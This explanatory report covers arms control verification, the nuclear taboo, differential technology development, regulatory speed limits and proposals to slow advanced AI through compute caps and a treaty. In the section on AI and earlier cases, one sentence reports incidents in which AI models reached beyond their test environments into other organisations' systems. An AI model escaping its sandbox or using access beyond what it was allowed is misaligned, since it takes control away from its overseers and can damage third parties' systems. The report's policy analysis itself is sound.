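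The United States and the Soviet Union also had difficulty verifying limits on nuclear missiles. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated after 1987. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but their government then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides settled on more limited inspections, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that could recognise banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

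The trade-off was most damaging in Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it still kept inspectors away from presidential palaces and the office responsible for Saddam's safety. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

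Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off did not cause all of that spending. Political scientists also offer other explanations. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* stresses that both sides must be willing in principle to make a deal before inspection matters. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states use arms control to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or make war less likely.

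Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it through an agreement, which costs less than an arms race. But they assume that both sides know how an arms race would turn out. In 1946 American officials expected to stay ahead for years, while Stalin expected to catch up. Even inspections that posed no security risk would not have settled that disagreement, so the trade-off between transparency and security is probably only part of the reason the Baruch Plan failed.

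By the same theory, better sensors would help because they reduce the need for inspectors, and openness would help because open societies are easier to observe from outside. A neutral inspectorate could also help by reporting only whether a state was complying, provided both sides trusted it to find violations and keep spies out.

### Can people uninvent a weapon?

Agreements to disarm would be safer if a country that broke one needed many years to rebuild its weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that this is possible, although most people assume it isn't because nobody can erase the physics. They think designing a bomb also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, that knowledge would be lost when they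 died. Nuclear weapons would then be uninvented in an important but limited sense, because anyone who wanted them would have to reinvent much of the technology.

According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the first atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

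The later American experience with Fogbank, a material used in warheads, shows both the strength and the limits of the argument. In the 2000s, officials needed Fogbank to refurbish an ageing warhead but found that they could no longer make it. The government had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who understood it had left. Engineers eventually made the material again, after years of delay and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

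One objection is that reinvention is much easier than invention. A new team would know that a bomb is possible and would have far better computers than the scientists of the 1940s. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and experts judged the result credible. A paper design is still far from a weapon, but the experiment suggests that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier to design than it was at Los Alamos.

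Several countries have also built bombs with much less help than MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument might suggest they needed. The hardest step for most of them was obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists these materials first among requirements that also include money, specialists and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. Lost skills would therefore delay a country, perhaps by years, but controls on nuclear material would probably matter more.

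The tacit knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons is unlikely to start disappearing while nine countries employ people to maintain their arsenals. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of such knowledge as one part of a larger process, in which a country also dismantles its weapons institutions and changes how it thinks about the weapons. On this view, losing the knowledge can make disarmament more durable, but governments must first decide to disarm.

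### Taboo, or lack of need?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, including North Vietnam and Iraq. She says leaders and the public gradually came to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable rather than as an ordinary military option.

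Some of Nina Tannenwald's best evidence for a taboo against using nuclear weapons comes from officials who disliked it. In a private meeting in 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo. They would have had no reason to say this to each other if military caution had been all that restrained them.

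Sceptics think states mainly give up weapons they do not need. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that nuclear weapons would do little good in Vietnam and might lead others to use them against American forces. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States already had a huge nuclear arsenal and had reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheaper alternative. The taboo against using nuclear weapons may also be weaker than it looks. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60% of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. But the case was hypothetical, and presidents have more information and more to lose than survey respondents.

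Lack of need cannot be the whole explanation either. The Soviet Union also had a huge nuclear arsenal in the 1970s, yet it expanded its biological programme after the United States had ended its own. If sceptics infer what a state needed only from what it kept, their claim becomes as hard to refute as the claim that every decisive technology gets built.

The two accounts are compatible, because a weapon with limited military value is easier to condemn, and once people have condemned it, a leader risks more political damage by using it. But the nuclear taboo applies only to use and has not led the nine nuclear states to disarm. It may also be weakening. New American guidance will embrace limited nuclear war, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026).

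### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its data exchanges in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that by then governments had abandoned the INF Treaty and agreements on surveillance flights and conventional forces in Europe.

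When New START expired, the United States and Russia had reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked, according to Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Those six months passed without a new agreement. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China. Its source said the two sides were not talking. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

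The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and did not commit to limiting their arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two.

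The United States and Russia can still count each other's missile silos by satellite, as they did under SALT I. But satellite images don't show how many warheads each missile carries, and each country could add warheads to missiles it already has. Checking the number of warheads would require on-site inspections, which neither country now has to allow.

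## Can a technology be redirected or paced instead of stopped?

Governments usually have options between banning a technology and letting it grow at full speed. They can steer money and talent towards a safer version, or let the risky version grow only as fast as people learn what it does. Neither approach needs the complete enforcement that made weapons bans so hard to negotiate, but both depend on knowledge that governments may not have.

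### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means influencing how fast each technology develops to help protective ones arrive before the dangers they address. He thought people could do this even when a ban would fail, and that no ban could be completely effective against a technology that was commercially valuable and needed no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation might be fatal if the technology were a machine that could copy itself and destroy the natural environment.

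Nielsen (2024) considers this view too dismissive of bans in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. A ban that determined actors can evade may still be useful, just as most people are better off with a lock even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for people who fund and regulate research. They describe three kinds of protective technology, which Sandberg illustrates in *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as coded locks on nuclear weapons do. A defensive technology limits the harm without changing the dangerous technology, as seat belts do. A substitute does the same job with less danger, as solar panels can when they replace coal.

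Societies can sometimes build defenses before a technology arrives, and the preparations for quantum computers are a strong example. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption now in use, but nobody has built one yet. Cryptographers know what form the attack would take, so they have designed codes that should resist it, and the US standards agency published the first of them in 2024.

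Sandberg points out that protective work needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each independently have a 20% chance of recognising a project's value, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The same arithmetic counts against bans. If ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous project is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 40%.

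### Telling protection from danger

The advice is useful only if people can tell in advance which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives several examples where they disagree. A missile shield protects the country that owns it, but it could also make that country more willing to strike first, because it would fear retaliation less. A vaccine saves lives, but an army that had vaccinated its own soldiers could spread the disease more safely. Nielsen found that well-informed people often say the answer is obvious but disagree about what it is.

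Opinions of Bostrom's original list have changed in the same way. He recommended speeding up surveillance, which many people now see as a tool of tyranny, and superintelligence, which he thought could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. *Differential technological development*, an early attempt at a calculation, found that faster progress in AI could easily reduce the overall risk of human extinction, but that different estimates of a few very uncertain quantities could reverse the result.

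Even specialists with good reason to look for dangerous research can miss it. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on how surfaces reflect radar waves, and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft.

Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they come from its defining feature. Before anybody had built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, which have many uses and indirect effects. This favours narrow protective projects that act directly on a known danger. Nielsen adds that independent judges should regularly reconsider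 whether a project is still protective.

### How research changes direction

Suppose a government does know which version it wants. Researchers may still prefer to improve the other one, because it already has more customers and better machines to build on. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model this with two sectors, clean and dirty, that make competing products such as solar and coal power. Scientists choose the sector where an invention would earn more. Three things affect their choice:

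- **Price:** the less advanced sector's products are scarcer and more expensive, which attracts scientists to it.
- **Market size:** a larger sector buys more of any new machine.
- **Existing technology:** each invention improves on the machines that the sector already has.

The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between the products. If ε is 2.5, a 1% rise in the relative price of dirty products reduces their use by 2.5% relative to clean ones. Suppose also that machines account for a third of production costs, and that research is equally likely to succeed in either sector. If A_c and A_d are the levels of clean and dirty technology, the model then reduces to

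profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = A_c/A_d

total output = A_c + A_d

dirty output = A_d × (A_d/(A_c + A_d))^(2/3)

Suppose clean technology starts at a level of 50 and dirty technology at 100. Clean research is half as profitable, so every scientist works on dirty technology, which improves by 4% a year while clean technology stands still. To reverse this, the government must subsidize clean research enough to more than double its profit. Clean technology then improves by 4% a year and overtakes dirty technology in the 18th year. After that, scientists prefer clean research even without the subsidy.

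| | Clean technology | Dirty technology | Total output | Dirty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 100 | 150 | 76 |
| Year 18, no subsidy | 50 | 203 | 253 | 175 |
| Year 18, with subsidy | 101 | 100 | 201 | 63 |
| Year 50, no subsidy | 50 | 711 | 761 | 679 |
| Year 50, subsidy ended in year 18 | 355 | 100 | 455 | 36 |

The temporary policy permanently changes the path of technology. The economy eventually grows as fast as it would have without the policy, but it stays almost 18 years behind, before counting the benefit of a cleaner environment. Starting ten years later makes this worse, because dirty technology has by then reached 148, and the subsidy must nearly triple the profit from clean research and last 28 years.

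Acemoglu and colleagues recommend taxing dirty production as well as subsidizing research, because a subsidy alone does little to reduce pollution in the early years. A tax alone could also redirect research, but it would have to be so high that it would damage the economy unnecessarily.

A temporary subsidy works only if the two products are close enough substitutes. With the same production costs, the elasticity of substitution between them, ε, must be at least 1.5 in the model. Between 1 and 1.5, dirty output keeps growing even after all research has moved to the clean sector, so the policy must be permanent. Below 1, the economy needs both products together, and the only way to avoid an environmental disaster is for the economy to stop growing.

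There is good evidence that research responds to prices. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, manufacturers made air conditioners more efficient, whereas earlier they had mainly made them cheaper. The review *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* finds ample support for this pattern. But the example of redirecting research from dirty to clean technology assumes that clean research will succeed as often as dirty research, and that the government has correctly identified the clean sector.

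### Replacing ozone-depleting chemicals

Around 1930, manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safer substitute for poisonous or flammable refrigerants, and they later used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. By the mid-1980s, factories were making about a million tonnes of CFCs a year.

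In 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of ozone damage grew and substitutes improved, members decided in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, and richer ones paid into a fund to help them switch.

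Good substitutes for many uses did not exist when the negotiations began. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped most of its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when strict rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could supply replacements in about five years if regulation created a market for them. This is the mechanism that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, with a legal limit in place of a tax.

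Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol originally covered. Its scientific advisers expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

Phasing out CFCs was easier partly because a few large companies made most of them and could profit from selling the replacements. Customers did not care which gas their refrigerators and spray cans used. Members of the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so countries had little to gain by refusing to join.

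Enforcement of the Montreal Protocol was imperfect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The breach probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, so Bostrom was right that imperfect enforcement can be enough for this kind of danger.

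The replacements also caused a new problem. Hydrofluorocarbons, which took over many of the old uses, don't damage the ozone layer, but a common one warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016, members agreed to reduce their use by at least 80% over about three decades. Twice in a century, the industry had adopted a safer refrigerant and later discovered that it posed a different danger. The policy was still a great success, partly because governments kept monitoring its effects and changed the rules.

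### Paying for cheaper solar power

Solar power was a harder case, because the substitute existed but cost far too much. In 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for 20 years to anyone who fed solar electricity into the grid. By 2004 small rooftop systems earned 57.4 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price. Other governments also offered subsidies, and Chinese manufacturers built enormous factories to meet the demand.

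The world had little more than a gigawatt of solar panels in 2000. Since then, manufacturers' total output has doubled about eleven times. Sandberg cites a fall in price of 20% per doubling, which over eleven doublings gives

1 − 0.8^11 = 91%

At the industry roadmap's higher rate of 26%, the fall would be 96%.

Subsidies helped lower the cost of solar panels, as did research and advances in other industries. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. German electricity customers paid for much of the early expansion through a surcharge for renewable energy, which peaked at 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017. By the time the government removed the surcharge from bills in 2022, about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour was enough to support a new rooftop system.

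Germany did not need anyone's agreement to do this, a major advantage over a moratorium. Its spending made panels cheaper everywhere, including in countries that cared little about the climate. In an earlier version of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, too, action by richer countries alone may be enough to prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty products are close substitutes.

Cheap solar power has not yet replaced fossil fuels. It supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, while fossil fuels supplied nearly 60%, and the world burned more coal that year than ever before. One reason is that demand for electricity keeps growing. Another is that panels produce nothing at night, so without cheap storage they can only partly replace a coal plant. Subsidies redirected solar research decades before the subsidies could do much to reduce coal use.

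### When there is no substitute

Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can steer a technology only when a substitute works nearly as well. Drago replies that the substitute may not exist yet, and that a harmful technology creates a market for whoever invents a less harmful version. Refrigerants and solar panels support Drago, since neither substitute was ready when people first wanted it. But in both cases a substitute was physically possible, and buyers did not want the harmful part of the original product. A government seeking a decisive weapon wants its capacity for harm, so a harmless version would be useless to it.

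Without a substitute, societies have to rely on safety and defensive technologies. Sandberg argues that technical solutions work best when they act directly on the cause of a problem, when everyone can agree whether they worked, and when engineers can improve something that already exists. Encryption that resists quantum computers meets all three conditions, but a defence against every disease somebody might engineer does not. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic for a similar reason: protecting a world in which many people have powerful AI would require good defences against every weapon of mass destruction it might help them build.

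Late protection can still be worthwhile. *Differential technology development* (2022) concludes that its approach can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely. Seat belts, for example, became common only decades after cars did. But protections added late often don't fit well with how a technology is already used. The US military resented the coded locks on nuclear weapons and was slow to install them, and according to one account it set the codes on some missiles to all zeros.

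### Speed limits

To pace an uncertain technology, a regulator lets people use it but limits how quickly they can expand it. This does not require anyone to find a safer version. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask which rule works best when a firm may know more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others.

The model includes two ways of learning about a technology. People learn by doing when they use it on a larger scale and see what happens. They learn by waiting when information arrives with time, for example because a side effect takes years to appear. Learning by doing is risky in the model, which assumes that a firm can never shrink after it expands. Learning by waiting delays any benefits.

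For example, suppose a firm can run a new technology at a scale of 0, 1 or 10 in each of two years, but can never reduce the scale. There is an 80% chance that the technology is good, in which case each unit of scale brings society 1 unit of benefit a year. Otherwise it is bad, and each unit of scale does 3 units of harm a year. Using the technology for a year, even at a scale of 1, shows whether it is good or bad. Waiting a year without using it reveals a bad technology only half the time.

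| Plan | Result if good | Average result if bad | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 10 | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Start at 1, then go to 10 if it is good | 11 | −6 | 7.6 |
| Start at 0, then go to 10 unless danger appears | 10 | −15 | 5 |

Society does best if the firm starts small. But suppose the firm bears only a third of the harm. It then expects to gain 12 by starting at full scale, which is 10, and 8.4 by starting small, so without regulation it starts at full scale. An adaptive speed limit would cap the scale at 1 in the first year, then raise the cap to 10 if the technology is good and leave it at 1 if it is bad. The average result for society would be 7.6, compared with 0.4 if the cap stayed at 1 whatever people learned.

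A tax could also work, but unlike the speed limit, it can fail if the regulator underestimates how much the firm stands to earn. If the regulator charged the firm each year for the harm it is expected to do to others, the firm would choose to start small. But if a good technology would earn the firm 2 per unit instead of 1, the firm would pay the tax and start at 10 anyway, and society's average result would drop back to 4.

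The speed limit also works if the firm has secret information, such as its own test results showing whether the technology is good. If the technology is bad, the firm stays at 0 to avoid losing money, and society's average result rises to 8.8. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a general version of this. Because the firm is always more willing to take risks than society is, any information that makes the firm hold back would make society want to hold back too. The worst case for the regulator is therefore a firm that knows nothing extra. In that case, the speed limit gives the same result the regulator would have chosen if it had run the technology itself, and no other rule can guarantee more.

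They also show that, among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator will never want to abandon. At each date it allows what the regulator would choose then anyway, so a firm gains nothing by waiting for the regulator to change its mind. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper, reached a similar conclusion about a cap on scale alone, in a model that did not include time.

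These guarantees cover the worst case, so a regulator that knew a firm well might get a better average result from another rule. The model also has only one firm and no foreign rivals, and it assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and wants what is best for society. A speed limit doesn't help when an organisation is too cautious, like the review boards that held up vaccine trials.

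### How slow is best?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a more cautious answer by assuming that society learns only by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

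In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t quiet years, the odds that it is still to come are

μ/(1 − μ) = 0.25 × e^(−0.05t)

where μ is the probability. It drops from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes are stuck with it, and the damage in each is one to five times what the sector produces. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, their formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years. About 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40.

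If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology's power, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few decades of delay make little difference to their total value.

The example exaggerates the case for waiting because the two technologies start out equally good, so switching gains nothing at first. It also assumes that society learns just as quickly if nobody uses the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that trying the technology in a few sectors might teach people more, which would favour a small early start like the one in the two-year example. They add that faster adoption could be best if other rules prevented misuse.

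Acemoglu and Lensman agree with Koh and Sanguanmoo that firms left alone would usually adopt the technology too fast. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector, but it could not stop the most dangerous sectors from switching first if the danger fell mainly on other people. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the riskiest sectors until it has a longer safety record, while letting the others use it.

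### The costs of delay

A delay can also do harm. The most obvious cost is the benefits that people go without in the meantime, and some of these are lost for good, since a patient who dies while waiting for a drug gains nothing when it arrives. In the two-year example, starting small costs society 9 if the technology is good and saves 54 if it is bad. If p is the chance that it is bad, the limit is worthwhile only if

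54p > 9(1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 14%. The limit must also teach people something. If neither a small trial nor a year of waiting gave any information, starting small would lower the average result from 4 to 2.2.

*Too fast to adjust* (2026) gives a similar rule for the spread of AI through an economy that needs time to adapt. Gradual adoption at speed κ is better than instant adoption if

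g < (C(∞) − C(κ)) / (B(∞) − B(κ))

Here g measures how much the technology adds to productivity, C is the cost of adjusting to it, B is the value of the gains per unit of g, and ∞ stands for instant adoption. In words, slowing down is worthwhile if it saves more in adjustment costs than it gives up in gains.

Slower growth can also give societies time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit remains the best rule if protective research or new laws can turn a bad technology into a good one, a possibility that makes waiting more valuable. But Sandberg notes that delaying a technology can leave people exposed to other dangers it might have protected them against.

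Another drawback is a rush when the limit ends. Suppose a moratorium holds the use of a technology constant for three years, while the money, equipment and trained staff available for it double every year. When the moratorium ends, users could expand eightfold at once, and nobody would have seen the effects at intermediate scales. Solar developers in China showed how strongly people respond to a fixed date when they installed about 93 gigawatts in May 2025, just before less generous pricing rules took effect, and about 14 gigawatts in June.

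Regulators can reduce this danger by raising a limit in steps. If investors expect the limit to last, they will also build up less equipment while it is in place. An adaptive limit can still jump, as it does from 1 to 10 in the two-year example, but only after there is evidence that the technology is safe.

Rules can also outlive their purpose, or serve a purpose other than the stated one. Canada banned margarine in 1886, largely to protect dairy farmers from competition, and kept the ban until 1949 except for a break around the First World War. Strict drug laws affected research for longer than they affected drug use, and scientists have only recently returned to studying psychedelics as possible treatments.

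The usual remedy is an expiry date, but a fixed date also encourages a rush. Regular reviews avoid this problem, and they worked well under the Montreal Protocol, whose members changed the timetable as the science and the substitutes improved. Pauses can also be hard to judge afterwards. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments now looks premature, because people have learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm. But a good outcome does not prove that caution was a mistake. In the two-year example, starting small is the better choice even though the technology turns out well four times out of five.

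Somebody also has to decide what the evidence shows, and Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say who should. A cautious regulator tends to keep a limit low for too long, while one that depends on the industry tends to raise it too soon.

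## Could the development of advanced AI be slowed?

Some AI companies have begun calling for limits that would restrain them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down, soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned of the danger to humanity. Each could have slowed his own company's work without the others, but as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains, their proposals depend on rivals and governments joining in, and competition, profit and opposition from President Trump make that difficult.

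### AI and the earlier cases

Profit sets AI apart from most technologies that societies have held back. Korzekwa doubted that anyone in the AI Impacts cases had been strongly tempted to proceed, but AI companies clearly are. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

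It is more encouraging that only a handful of companies lead the field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance it. That is far more than the 150 people who met at Asilomar, who, unlike AI companies, had no product to sell. But it is still few enough for governments to regulate.

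AI is about as visible as nuclear missiles. A satellite can photograph a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, just as it can count missile silos but not the warheads in them.

People already use AI every day, so trying to ban it altogether would resemble the prohibitions in Kelly's survey, most of which failed. A ban on more powerful systems would take nothing away from existing users. It would be closer to the decisions in Maas's survey not to build something, although investors have already paid for much of the equipment.

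The danger of advanced AI could make an agreement to slow it easier to reach, because a system that nobody can control would threaten its builders along with everyone else. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that takes the danger lightly can draw a more cautious one into a race, and Trump has promised not to "stifle" the technology.

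Like nuclear power, AI has had visible accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems.

### Why most plans target compute

Governments have found it easier to control enriched uranium than knowledge of how to design a bomb. Most plans for slowing AI likewise focus on compute rather than ideas. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the number used in a training run is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5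 times a year.

Training advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The data centres that house the chips are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of power. A government can therefore look for large training runs by watching a few factories and data centres.

Regulators could instead test finished models for dangerous abilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues object that testers can miss dangers they did not think to look for. Somebody could also steal a finished model. Compute is a cruder measure, but a developer must plan its use before training starts, which gives a regulator time to step in. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify models that need closer scrutiny, as did the American executive order that Trump revoked.

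### How a compute limit wears out

Developers also make progress by finding better algorithms, which extract more capability from the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If so, a training run of C operations, carried out t years from now, will achieve as much as a run of

C × 3^t

operations would today. Suppose governments set a fixed cap of 10^24 operations:

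| Years after the cap begins | Compute needed to match a 10^24 run of year 0 | Year-0 compute that a run at the cap is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 2.43 × 10^26 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a cap on compute becomes 3^5 = 243 times looser after five years, even if nobody changes or breaks the rule. The threefold rate is an average from years when researchers had more and more compute for experiments, so a strict cap might slow it. Efficiency can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated 7.2 times, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

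The cost of using AI is falling even faster than the compute needed to train it to a given level. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. These prices are for running a trained model, and they also reflect cheaper chips and more efficient software, so they do not show that the compute needed for training is falling 13-fold a year.

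A training cap also becomes less effective as models get cheaper to run, because it does not stop people from running more copies of existing models or letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which can improve the result. If those copies can do AI research, they may also speed up the search for better algorithms.

A regulator can lower the cap on compute as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a standing panel of experts, who would reduce it whenever a new model matched an older one's test scores with less compute. But if algorithms keep improving, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They conclude that a lasting limit on compute also requires a limit on research.

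### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI, a Californian organisation, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The United States and China would lead a council governing the agreement and press other countries to join. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

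These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Under them, people could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would require.

Member states would locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking.

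The research limits would cover work on more capable general-purpose AI and anything that would make the treaty harder to verify. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and spying. Inspectors would also make sure that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of secret research.

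The rules for chips depend heavily on the research ban. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them running at 40% of that speed would take about five years to complete 10^24 operations. Without the ban, if efficiency tripled each year, the same chips could achieve the same result in less than seven months after two years of gains, outside any monitored facility. A little over four years into the treaty, a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, would match one that had been illegal at the start.

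*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), by three members of MIRI, assesses whether the tools for such a halt are ready. (Peter Barnett is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) They see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. But devices that let a chip report its location or enforce rules on its own use do not yet exist even as working prototypes, and methods for monitoring research need considerable work. Until the devices exist, verification would rely heavily on inspectors.

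Inspections again raise Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. A data centre may hold military work or a company's most valuable algorithms, and Scher and colleagues accept that inspections might leak sensitive information. *Technical Requirements* includes an alternative, pausing the production of advanced AI chips, which would reduce this problem because rival states could check from outside that factories were idle, much as they once counted battleships. But existing chips would stay in use, so a pause becomes less effective the longer governments wait to begin it.

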